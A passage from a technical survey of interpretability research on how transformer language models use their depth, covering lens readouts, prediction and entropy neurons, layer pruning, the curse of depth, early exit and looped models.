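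Some models may change coordinates very late. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports that the logit lens failed at the final layer of a Qwen model, scoring 0.002 on a geography task where a tuned lens scored 0.576. Even a tuned lens did not solve the problem in Gemma, which suggests that Gemma's final layer has a different structure.

### Neurons that raise and lower scores

Much of the change in content probably comes from the MLPs, whose output is largest near the end of the model. For a neuron with output weights $w_{\text{out}}$, the product $W_U w_{\text{out}}$ has one entry per token, which gives the neuron's effect on that token's logit if we ignore normalization.

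*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) sorts neurons by the shape of this list. High kurtosis means that a neuron strongly affects a few tokens and barely affects the rest. The direction of the effect comes from the skew:

$$\text{skew} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[(x-\mu)^3]}{\sigma^3}$$

Suppose a neuron raises one token in a hundred by 1 and leaves the others unchanged. Its effects across the vocabulary then have an excess kurtosis of 95 and a skew of 9.8. If the neuron lowers those tokens by 1 instead, the kurtosis stays the same and the skew becomes −9.8.

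| Type of neuron | Pattern in the list | Example in GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | High kurtosis, positive skew | Raises tokens for years |
| Suppression | High kurtosis, negative skew | Lowers tokens that contain an opening parenthesis |
| Partition | High variance | Raises tokens that begin with a space and lowers the rest |

This method assumes that activations are positive. In the gated MLPs of many current models, a neuron's activation is the product of two branches and can be negative, which reverses the neuron's effect. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) therefore combines the skew with the cosine similarity between the two branches' input weights, which indicates whether their product is usually positive. Counts based on the skew alone may mislabel some neurons in models such as Llama and Qwen.

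Lad and colleagues used the skew to count both types in 11 models. Prediction neurons appeared about halfway through the layers, became most common about 85% of the way through, and then declined. In the last few layers, suppression neurons outnumbered them. The proportions varied widely between model families. In Microsoft's Phi models, prediction neurons made up nearly 15% of a layer and suppression neurons 25%, at least three times their shares in GPT-2 or Pythia.

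As prediction neurons became more common, the KL divergence between the logit lens's distribution and the final one began to fall steeply. Although Lad and colleagues remark that this divergence is low in the early layers, it must start high, because it falls later and they say themselves that the early layers make very little progress towards a prediction. In *Darkness Visible*, for example, the logit lens ranked the correct token first less than 10% of the time in the first half of a 12-layer model.

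The two trends coincide, but other things change at the same depth, so this does not prove that prediction neurons cause the fall. Phi-1 has fewer prediction neurons than the other Phi models and its divergence falls more slowly, which supports the link. However, the divergence keeps falling after prediction neurons start to decline, and in Pythia it sometimes falls faster. Lad and colleagues suspect that suppression neurons or other mechanisms take over at that point.

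To find out whether such neurons work together, the researchers tested how well the neurons' activations predict the fragment "ing". They gave GPT-2 XL passages of 24 tokens, half of which continued with "ing", and trained linear probes on the 32 most active prediction and suppression neurons. Any group of neurons did better than a single one. The best single neurons were suppression neurons, which did about as well as the model. Groups of prediction neurons did better than the model.

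Comparing the probe with the model is not quite fair, because the probe only has to choose between "ing" and anything else, while the model has to rank its whole vocabulary. Probes also usually do better with more inputs. The experiment therefore shows that information about "ing" is spread over several neurons, but not that the model adds up their contributions like votes. To show that, the researchers would have to remove the neurons and measure the effect on the model's predictions.

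### Sharper or flatter predictions

In most models, the logit lens's distributions become less uncertain towards the output. Suppression neurons can contribute to this, but lowering scores does not always reduce entropy. Take the three words "muddy", "steep" and "closed", with logits of 2, 1 and 0:

| Change | Probabilities | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67%, 24%, 9% | 1.20 bits |
| Lower "steep" by 2 | 84%, 4%, 11% | 0.76 bits |
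| Lower "muddy" by 1 | 42%, 42%, 16% | 1.47 bits |

A model can sharpen its prediction by suppressing competing tokens or flatten it by suppressing the most likely token, and both may happen in practice. In some Pythia models, entropy rises again in the last layers, which Lad and colleagues interpret as a correction for overconfidence. Their later name for this stage, "residual calibration", therefore fits better than "residual sharpening".

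### Neurons that regulate confidence

Some neurons in the last layer, called entropy neurons, change how confident a model is without much effect on which token it ranks first. Researchers had already noticed neurons in GPT-2 with large output weights but almost no direct effect on the logits, which was puzzling because weight decay tends to shrink weights that do nothing useful. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, found that these neurons work through the final normalization.

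The unembedding is almost insensitive to some directions in the residual stream, about a dozen out of 768 in GPT-2 Small. A neuron that writes in these directions barely changes the logits directly, but it makes the vector longer. Normalization then scales down the whole vector, including the parts that determine the logits, and this brings the logits closer together.

For example, suppose the stream has two numbers and normalization divides the vector by its length. The unembedding rows are (2, 0) for "loan" and (−2, 0) for "muddy", so the unembedding uses only the first number. The vector (3, 0) becomes (1, 0), which gives logits of 2 and −2 and a probability of 98% for "loan". If an entropy neuron adds 4 to the second number, the vector (3, 4) becomes (0.6, 0.8). The logits shrink to 1.2 and −1.2, and the probability of "loan" falls to 92%, though it still ranks first.

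To test this explanation, Stolfo and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with its average value and measured how much the model's loss changed. They then repeated the test with the normalization's divisor held fixed. For 100 random neurons, fixing the divisor made no significant difference. For six entropy neurons, it removed much of the effect, and in some cases nearly all of it. They found entropy neurons in GPT-2, Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama 2-7B. Analyzing only which tokens a neuron promotes would miss them.

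One entropy neuron in GPT-2 Small makes correct predictions slightly worse but limits the loss when the model gives a wrong token a high probability. In one text, GPT-2 gave a high probability to "Mes" continuing as "Mesotherapy", which was wrong, and the neuron's activity reduced the loss.

The same neuron also responds to repetition. When the researchers gave GPT-2 the same 100 tokens twice, it predicted the second copy much more confidently. Capping the neuron's activation at its average level from the first copy reduced the entropy of the model's predictions by up to another 70%, so the neuron normally keeps the model from becoming even more certain. The neuron's activation fell when the researchers disabled attention heads that detect repeated text, which suggests that those heads help trigger it.

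Stolfo and colleagues also described token frequency neurons, which change each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency in the training text. These neurons move the output towards or away from the overall token frequencies, which are a reasonable default when a model is unsure. One such neuron in Pythia 410M moves the output towards these frequencies by suppressing common tokens, because the model on average gives common tokens more probability than their frequency justifies.

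Large weights are an unreliable sign of entropy neurons. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) found that entropy neurons in Llama-3-8B have smaller output weights than other neurons. It therefore dropped weight size as a criterion and selected neurons that write mainly in the ignored directions and have little direct effect on the logits, which gave 12 in the last layer of Phi-1.5. With a similar criterion, *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* found only two in the last layer it examined.

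### Early guesses and later revisions

These neurons adjust scores late in the model. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2026) follows predictions from the first layer onwards, applying the tuned lens to every layer of GPT-2 XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 2-7B and Llama 3-8B. The researchers gave the models Wikipedia passages cut off at random points and sorted each layer's top token by how common it is.

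In Pythia's first layer, more than 75% of the top predictions were among the ten most common tokens, such as determiners and prepositions, compared with only about a third of the final predictions. Most first-layer predictions had changed by the final layer, including about 80% of those among the ten most common tokens and almost all of those outside the top thousand. Gupta and colleagues call this pattern "guess-then-refine". They explain that early layers have gathered little context, and without context the best guess is a common token.

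The depth at which the final prediction first ranked first depended on the kind of token. Both models in this table have 32 layers:

| Token the model finally predicts | Pythia-6.9B | Llama 3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner, such as "the" | Layer 5 | Layer 5 |
| Noun, verb or adjective | About layer 20 | About layer 20 |
| Answer to a factual question, one token | Layer 15 | Layer 20 |
| First token of a longer factual answer | Layer 25 | Layer 25 |

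The later tokens of a factual answer became the top prediction at earlier layers. For three-token answers in Pythia, this happened at about layer 27 for the first token, layer 20 for the second and layer 12 for the third. Once "New" and "York" are in the text, "City" is easy to predict. These figures are for correct answers, where longer answers needed more layers than one-token ones. That difference disappeared when the models answered wrongly.

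Determiners arrive early partly because of the early guesses. If a lens shows "the" at layer 1 for most texts, that guess will be right whenever the model finally predicts "the", even if the model has processed no context by then. Gupta and colleagues reduced this problem by also recording when a token reaches the top rank for the last time. Function words such as "the" still came before nouns and verbs.

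The researchers also studied tasks with a fixed set of answers, such as multiple-choice questions. In the first half of the model, the valid options A, B, C and D came to rank highest in the readout. The later layers then selected one of them.

They checked this using patching instead of a lens. They took the vector at the answer position from a task with the answers "positive" and "negative", and inserted it into a run on a multiple-choice question. The model still answered with a letter after an early patch, but answered "positive" or "negative" after a late one. In three of the four models, this change came at about the layer where the lens ranked all the valid options at the top. In Llama 3-8B it did not, partly because the invalid answer "neutral" also ranked highly.

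The patching result shows that, by the later layers, the vector at the answer position determines which kind of answer the model will give. The vector could do this by encoding the task rather than a list of candidate tokens. Similarly, the vector at the last token of a factual prompt encodes the relation before the model has extracted the answer.

### Candidates from the first layer

In *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (May 2026), Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni gave more weight to what early layers get right. They trained "representation lenses", which are the same kind of lens as the tuned lens, on eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. These lenses often ranked the model's final prediction first at layers well before those where the logit lens could find it.

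They also used the lenses to divide each model into phases. From each layer's lens matrix, they took the directions in the residual stream that the lens changes most, and measured how well these directions matched those of the next layer. The match improved at first, stayed roughly level through the middle and declined near the output. The two bends in this curve gave three phases, with these average lengths and rates at which the final token ranked first:

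| Phase | Share of depth | Representation lens | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates appear | 20% | Rises to about 35% | About 1% |
| One candidate gains on the others | 59% | Rises to about 56% | 3–10% |
| The winner moves into the output's coordinates | 21% | Rises further | 30–50% |

The paper's figures for the first layer range from about 20% to 33%. At that layer, the final token was about twice as likely to be in the top five as to rank first. This ratio fell steadily with depth, which fits the idea of a choice among candidates. In the last phase, the layers' additions to the stream became up to ten times as large and were concentrated in fewer directions. The MLPs contributed more than attention during this phase in all eight models.

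Deeper models had a longer middle phase. For every ten extra layers, it grew by about nine layers in Qwen2.5 and six in OLMo 2, while the other two phases grew little or not at all. Lombardo and colleagues conclude that deeper models use most of their additional capacity to choose among candidates.

The method does not support a conclusion this strong. The lenses are trained only to predict the output, so whatever the middle layers do looks like progress towards some output token. These layers also retrieve facts and identify bridge entities, and the extra layers could be doing more of that. Lombardo and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational and that they did not intervene on the models.

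The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. If the model's top prediction at the first layer matches its final one 20–33% of the time, the model later revises 67–80% of these predictions, close to Gupta and colleagues' rates. Many of the early predictions that match may also be common tokens. In Pythia, about 75% of first-layer predictions were among the ten most common tokens, and about a fifth of those survived, so common tokens alone would produce a match in roughly 15% of all cases. The final token can therefore often be recovered early when it is easy to guess, but much less often when it depends on the wider context.

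### The model's guesses or the lens's

Both accounts depend on trained lenses, which may add information from their own training. The logit lens needs no training, and in early layers it shows the opposite of guess-then-refine, with most of its top tokens outside the thousand most common. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the logit lens's well-known failures in early layers and give several reasons to trust the tuned lens.

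Gupta and colleagues argue that the tuned lens, averaged over many texts, gives each token about the same probability as the final layer does. But a lens could do this without extracting anything from the vector, because it is trained to match the model's final distributions, and the best single answer for all texts is the average of those distributions. Such a lens might rank "the" first every time, with a probability of only 5%. Gupta and colleagues also argue that a bias in the lens would affect all layers equally, since they all have the same training objective. This does not follow, because a lens relies most on a default answer at the layers where it can extract the least from the vector.

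Their retraining test is more convincing. They trained a new lens for Pythia-6.9B in which "the" counted for a thousandth as much as usual. "The" was still the second most common top prediction in the early layers. This is hard to explain as a bias the lens learned from the word's frequency, although the test covers only one token.

The representation lenses' accuracy at the first layer also shows that they use information about the particular text. "The" makes up about 4–5% of the text, so a lens that always ranked the same token first would be right no more often than that. The representation lenses were right at least four times as often. But the information they use might be little more than the current token. During training, a lens can learn to translate the vector for "United" into "States", whether or not the model has begun to predict "States" itself.

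The tuned lens's constant bias, which explained its advantage in the first third of Sonnet 4.5, is another reason for doubt. Gupta and colleagues could remove this bias from their lenses and see how many of the common tokens disappear. To show that later layers refine an early guess, researchers would also have to change the guess and check whether the final prediction changes. Until then, "guess" describes what a lens can predict from an early vector, and the model may not use that prediction.

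### How intermediate concepts disappear

The switch from "orange" to "edly" is a single example from one model. *The Elephant in the Question* (Braun, Rohrbach and Cavallaro, November 2026) tested for a similar loss in models that generate both text and images. Its method, V-Lens, takes the vector at one token, adjusts its average and spread to suit a chosen layer, and inserts it at that layer in place of "thing" in the request "a photo of a thing". The model's own image generator then draws the result, so the method needs no trained lens.

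They asked two-step questions such as "On which continent does the biggest land animal live?" and kept those that a model answered correctly without naming the intermediate concept, here an elephant. The model drew three pictures of each vector. The concept counted as visible if at least two of the three pictures showed it, as judged by a majority of three other models.

The clearest loss was in Show-o2, which has 28 layers. Immediately before the answer, the concept was visible for 11 of 15 questions at layer 24 and for none at layer 27. This probably didn't happen because the V-Lens fails at layer 27. In plain sentences such as "Yesterday I saw an elephant on my way home", the vector at the concept's own token produced the right picture in all 15 cases at both layers. Layer 27 is also where the researchers insert vectors into Show-o2, so vectors from that layer need the least adjustment.

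The result may not apply to other models. In the four others that the researchers tested this way, the concept was usually visible at the last word of its description. Just before the answer, however, it was visible in only one of them, for at most 4 of 13 questions, so there was little or nothing at that position that could be lost in the final layers.

Late layers could make a concept disappear by writing its negative into the stream, as Lad and colleagues' account of suppression neurons suggests, or by adding much larger vectors in other directions. Suppose the vector (2, 0) encodes an elephant and the last layers add (0, 10) for "Africa". The cosine similarity between the stream and the elephant direction falls from 1 to about 0.2, although the elephant component is unchanged. The large additions that Lombardo and colleagues found in the last phase make this second mechanism plausible.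 Adding the same large vector to two different ones also makes them more alike, which might contribute to the late reconvergence of word senses. To distinguish the two mechanisms, researchers could measure the concept's component in the stream before and after the last layers, without normalizing the stream.

In either case, losing the concept may do little harm, because attention at later positions can still copy it from the layers where it was present. A model that outputs "edly" can still represent an orange at the next token.

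## Whether models use all their layers

A transformer can carry out only as many steps in sequence as it has layers. A deeper model could use its extra layers to solve problems that need longer chains of steps, or it could do the same work as a shallower model in smaller increments. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) compared 132 open models and found that deeper ones generally performed better, even after allowing for other aspects of size. But they found little sign of longer chains inside individual models.

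### What changes at mid-depth

Their main subject was Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers. They first measured how much each layer adds relative to what the residual stream already contains:

$$\text{relative contribution} = \frac{\|a_l + m_l\|}{\|h_l\|}$$

Here $a_l$ and $m_l$ are the attention and MLP outputs of layer $l$, and $h_l$ is the stream it receives. On ten school maths problems, this ratio stayed fairly steady through the first half of the model, dropped sharply around the middle and rose again only in the last few layers. The outputs of much of the first half partly cancelled what was already in the stream, while those of the second half mostly reinforced it.

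A small addition can still matter, so the researchers also skipped layers one at a time and measured how much the output of each later layer changed. If a later layer normally adds (3, 4) but adds (3, 3) after the skip, the change is 20% of the original output's length. Skipping a layer in the first half changed later layers' outputs considerably, but skipping one in the second half changed them little. So the late layers hardly build on one another, though they were about as important for the model's prediction as the early ones.

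In another test, the researchers skipped a layer only at earlier tokens and measured the effect on later ones. Skipping a layer in the second half had almost no effect on later tokens, except for a few layers at the very top. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half mainly refines the current prediction and computes little that later tokens reuse. Some decline with depth is unavoidable, because layer 70's output can reach later tokens only through attention in the ten layers above it, while layer 10 has seventy layers above it. But that would make the effect decline gradually, and the measured effect dropped sharply about halfway up.

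### Do harder problems use more layers?

If a model solves a problem step by step, longer problems should make more use of the later layers. Csordás and colleagues tested this with a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's effect $e_l$ on later tokens:

$$d = \frac{\sum_l l\, e_l}{\sum_l e_l}$$

In a three-layer model, effects of 3, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.67, and effects of 1, 2 and 3 give 2.33. The score did not rise with the difficulty of maths problems or with the number of hops in factual questions. But it counts only effects on later tokens, so it misses any extra computation a late layer does for the token it is predicting.

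Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, looked for the depth at which Qwen2.5 models switch from computing to refining. They used three markers: where layers begin to reinforce the stream, where the KL divergence between the logit lens and the final prediction falls below half its maximum, and where the two share more than 30% of their top five tokens. On a test of everyday reasoning, the instruction-tuned models gave these depths:

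| Model | Reinforcement begins | KL divergence halves | Top tokens overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B (28 layers) | 61% | 79% | 86% |
| 7B (28 layers) | 64% | 93% | 96% |
| 14B (48 layers) | 58% | 85% | 96% |
| 32B (64 layers) | 69% | 95% | 97% |

Hu and colleagues emphasise that the first marker stays at a similar relative depth as models grow. They also found no consistent shift on harder tasks or in models trained to write long chains of thought, and infer that such models improve by writing more rather than by computing more per token. But the markers place the start of refinement at different depths, 38 percentage points apart in the 14B row. They can also vary erratically between tasks. The KL marker put the switch in one 1.5B reasoning model at layer 20 on everyday reasoning, layer 1 on school maths and layer 24 on competition maths. The researchers acknowledge this instability.

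Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, suspected that averaging over many tokens had hidden real differences. They wrote family stories that link two people through two to ten relations and end just before the word for their relationship. If Ann is Ben's sister and Ben is Cara's son, the next word should be "daughter". The answer is one token, so the researchers could follow a single pass through the layers.

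In several of the larger models, including Llama 3.1 8B, the logit lens began to show correct answers several layers earlier for short stories than for long ones. Most smaller models showed no such difference. Patching showed that information about a relation generally moved to other tokens at earlier layers when the story was longer, leaving more layers to combine it. Curth and colleagues call these results limited evidence that pretrained models adapt their use of depth.

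The pattern was clearer in GPT-2 and Pythia models whose weights were all fine-tuned on the task, but these models lost their general language ability and did worse on stories longer than those in training. A general-purpose model may be less able to adapt its layers to the task, because the same layers also have to join word fragments and handle every other kind of text.

### A stretched version of a smaller model

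Csordás and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 1.5B, which has 28 layers, and Qwen2.5 14B, which has 48, to find out whether deeper models compute anything new. For every pair of layers, they trained a linear map to predict the larger model's activations from the smaller one's. The best matches were between layers at the same relative depth, such as a quarter of the way through each model. They conclude that the deeper model spreads the same kind of computation over more layers.

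This shows that the two models work in a similar order, but the best match may still be poor. Anything extra the larger model computes would appear in the part that the map fails to predict. The conclusion does agree with Lombardo and colleagues, who found that deeper models use most of their extra layers to choose among candidate tokens, though their method could not rule out other computation in those layers.

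Researchers have also taken the similarity of neighbouring layers as a sign of unused depth. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, show that much of this similarity arises because each layer adds its output to the stream. Suppose 30 layers have each added a vector of the same length, all at right angles to one another. If layer 31 adds another vector of that length, at right angles to all the others, the stream before and after it still has a cosine similarity of 0.98.

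They summarise the similarities in one number, effective depth, which works out as 1 divided by the average CKA over all pairs of layers, including each layer paired with itself:

$$D_{\text{eff}} = \frac{L^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L}\text{CKA}(i,j)}$$

Here $L$ is the number of layers. The value is $L$ if the layers' states are unrelated and 1 if they are all alike. But even when every layer adds something entirely new, the value is only $2L/(L+1)$, which is 1.97 for 64 layers, so a value near 2 doesn't mean that a model uses only two layers.

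Fifteen of the sixteen models that Gahtan and colleagues tested scored 20–44% below this reference, largely because the layers' additions resembled one another. This resemblance would fit a series of small adjustments in related directions, and the researchers warn against treating the gap as evidence of wasted layers.

### Removing the deeper layers

If the deeper layers only refine predictions, a model should work without many of them. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues tested this in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024), using seven models with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters. They removed the block of layers across which the stream changed direction least on ordinary text. This block was usually in the deeper part of the model. They then repaired the model by fine-tuning it on 164 or 328 million tokens of web text, a tiny amount compared with the original training.

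On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, accuracy stayed nearly level as more layers were removed, then dropped sharply to the level of random guessing. The drop came after removing 45–55% of the layers in Llama 2 models, 35% in Mistral 7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in Qwen models. Further training to repair the models made only a modest difference to these scores but restored most of their ability to predict ordinary text.

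Removing any layers from Llama 2 70B immediately lowered its scores on school maths problems and on choosing sensible continuations of a text. Its MMLU scores, however, held up even when it wrote out its reasoning, so the losses were not due to long answers alone. Gromov and colleagues suggest that shallow layers store much of the knowledge, while deeper ones matter more for reasoning.

More targeted training after pruning does not close this gap. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed a quarter of the layers and fine-tuned the models on answers written by the intact versions. Llama 3.1 8B kept about 90% of its original performance on classification tests, but only 63% on tasks where it had to write its own answer. The researchers then fine-tuned all the weights of pruned models on the kind of maths problem used in the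 test. Llama's score rose from 0.9% to 51.5%, still well below its original 79.3%, and Qwen2.5 7B's rose from 2.1% to 65.2%, compared with 89.4% before pruning.

Removing layers especially harms long chains of reasoning. *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (2025) reports that two reasoning models stopped benefiting from longer chains of thought after losing more than a very small number of layers. Accumulating errors could contribute to this. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 50-step chain correctly 61% of the time, but at 95% per step it succeeds only 8% of the time.

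How many layers seem dispensable thus depends on the test. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) draws the same conclusion from pruning several model families. Shallow layers mattered most when the researchers scored the likelihood of given text or tested retrieval, while middle and deep layers were essential for reasoning and for generating text.

### Work that is rare but necessary

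A layer can be vital for a few tokens yet barely affect the average loss. If removing a layer adds 5 bits of loss on one token in a thousand and nothing elsewhere, the average loss rises by only 0.005 bits per token. Methods that select layers for removal by their average effect on web text would readily remove such a layer.

Csordás and colleagues anticipated this problem and recorded each layer's largest effect instead of its average. But their main measurements used only ten prompts. If a layer is necessary for 1% of prompts, a random sample of ten will include none of those prompts about 90% of the time.

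Shrestha and colleagues removed single layers from Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Removing certain layers sharply reduced scores in maths and coding but barely affected summaries, and the depth of these layers varied between models. In Llama, removing layers near the middle also caused errors in sums as simple as (7 + 5) − 6. The researchers checked only the first token of the answer to these sums, so the damage was not just rambling or repetitive text.

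Removing layer 23 of 28 from Qwen sharply increased the number of unbalanced brackets in computer code. This layer is at 82% depth, well inside the second half, which seems only to refine predictions. The two findings are compatible because closing a bracket is a next-token prediction, and one wrong token can make a program fail.

The reply refutes the claim that late layers are useless, but it doesn't show that models use them efficiently. Shrestha and colleagues also found layers, including some of the deeper ones in Llama, that they could remove with little effect on any of their tests.

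### The curse of depth

In *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models* (2025), Sun, Song and colleagues trace the weakness of deep layers to where normalization is applied. Most current models use pre-layer normalization (Pre-LN), which rescales each layer's copy of the stream but not the stream itself. The stream can therefore keep growing while each layer's input stays the same size.

*Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives a simple version of the arithmetic. If every layer adds an independent random vector of length 1, the squared lengths add up on average:

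$$\mathbb{E}\left[\|h_L\|^2\right] = L$$

After 64 layers, the stream has a length of about 8. Another vector of length 1 at right angles to it would turn it by only 7 degrees. The next layer would need an output about eight times as long to overwrite the stream, and weight decay discourages the large weights that could produce such an output.

Sun and colleagues analyse how a layer's output responds to a small change in its input $x$. If $f$ is the attention or MLP part, then

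$$\frac{\partial\,[x + f(\text{norm}(x))]}{\partial x} = I + \frac{\partial f}{\partial\,\text{norm}(x)}\,\frac{\partial\,\text{norm}(x)}{\partial x}$$

Normalization divides by the stream's standard deviation $\sigma$, so the last factor shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sigma$. As the stream's variance $\sigma^2$ grows with depth, the second term fades, leaving only the identity matrix $I$. Under simplifying assumptions, Sun and colleagues prove that the variance grows at least linearly and at most exponentially. If the growth were close to this exponential bound, very deep layers would pass on their input almost unchanged.

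Their remedy, LayerNorm Scaling, multiplies the normalized input of layer $l$ by $1/\sqrt{l}$, so the input to layer 16 is a quarter of its usual size. Deep layers then add less to the residual stream, which grows more slowly, and each addition is less likely to be negligible compared with the sum of the earlier ones. The upper bound on the stream's variance grows less than quadratically with depth instead of exponentially. In a model with 1 billion parameters, perplexity improved from 17.02 to 15.71.

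To isolate the cause, Sun and colleagues trained two small models that differed only in where they normalized. In the Pre-LN model, removing most layers after the first did little harm. In the other, which normalized the stream after each addition, the deeper layers mattered most. This is good evidence that the placement of normalization affects how models use depth. However, a layer whose derivative is close to the identity responds weakly only to small changes in its input. What it adds can still decide the prediction, as it does in the late layers of Llama 3.1 70B.

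Later experiments also cast doubt on the remedy. Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025), in *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, trained models with 1.7 billion parameters and found that LayerNorm Scaling lowered the depth score instead of raising it. They got better results by starting with a shallow model and repeatedly inserting copies of its middle layers during training. On one reasoning task, an ordinary model reached its final accuracy by layer 18, while the grown models' accuracy kept rising up to the last layer. Their best grown model scored 18.6% on maths word problems, against 13.8% for the ordinary model, though both predicted text equally well. All these models used Pre-LN, so Pre-LN alone does not force the late layers to be idle.

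Models can still be too deep. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) reports that layers became less effective and more redundant as Pre-LN models got deeper. *LayerRoPE* (2026) tested models of up to 512 layers. Standard Pre-LN models stopped improving after 256 layers, and those with LayerNorm Scaling got worse beyond 96. The 256-layer limit is far above the 80 layers of Llama 3.1 70B, so a layer can contribute little on most measures and still be worth adding.

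### Stopping early

Some predictions settle before the last layer, and early exit uses this to save computation. The model reads out a prediction at intermediate layers and stops processing a token once the prediction seems stable, for example when the top token's probability passes a set threshold. If 40% of tokens stop at layer 8 of 32 and the rest use every layer, the average token uses 22.4 layers, 30% fewer than the full 32.

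Gupta and colleagues found that function words such as "the" become the model's top guess at much earlier layers than nouns and verbs do, so the amount of computation that could be saved varies between tokens. It is hard to tell whether an early guess is final without running the remaining layers, because most of the first layer's top guesses later change.

*VALSE* (2026) describes a related method. A small network estimates an input's difficulty after two layers, and a router then decides which later layers to skip. In the prototype, the correlation between estimated difficulty and the number of layers used was −0.017, so the estimate had essentially no influence on the routing.

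Stopping early also means that a token has no vectors in the upper layers, where attention for later tokens uses vectors from every earlier position. One solution is to copy the token's last computed vector upwards. This should usually do little harm if late layers barely affect later tokens, as Csordás and colleagues found.

Early exit requires only that easy tokens don't need the later layers. Those layers may still do distinct and necessary work for harder tokens. Early exit also conflicts with attempts to make models use their full depth. The grown models' predictions kept changing up to the last layer, so stopping them early would reduce accuracy more.

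### Running the same layers again

A looped model passes the stream through the same layers several times, so it can take more steps without more weights. If it performs as well as an ordinary model with the same number of steps, the ordinary model did not need different weights for each step. A looped model can also learn a fact once and use it at several depths, which is how Zhang and colleagues overcame two-hop failures in a small model.

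Csordás and colleagues compared an ordinary transformer with MoEUT, a model that shares its layers, after training both on maths problems. MoEUT used more of its depth. The researchers also varied whether the models learned to predict the question as well as the answer. On multiplication and division problems longer than those in training, accuracy was:

| Model | Trained on question and answer | Trained on answer only |
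|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 41% | 48% |
| MoEUT | 36% | 63% |

Sharing layers helped only when the model did not have to predict the question. The wording of a question is often unpredictable, so learning to predict it may take up capacity the model needs for the answer. Language models normally train on all kinds of text, which suggests that the training objective, as well as the architecture, limits how they use depth. However, these models had only about 244 million parameters, and the task was narrow.

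The grown models fall between a stack of separate layers and a loop. Their inserted layers begin as copies and then change independently. By the end of training, the middle of the model consists of blocks of four layers. These blocks can swap places with relatively little damage, but each layer within a block has its own role. A model may therefore need several kinds of layer, but not a different kind at every depth. The first and last layers are harder to replace with a loop because they specialise in reading and producing tokens.
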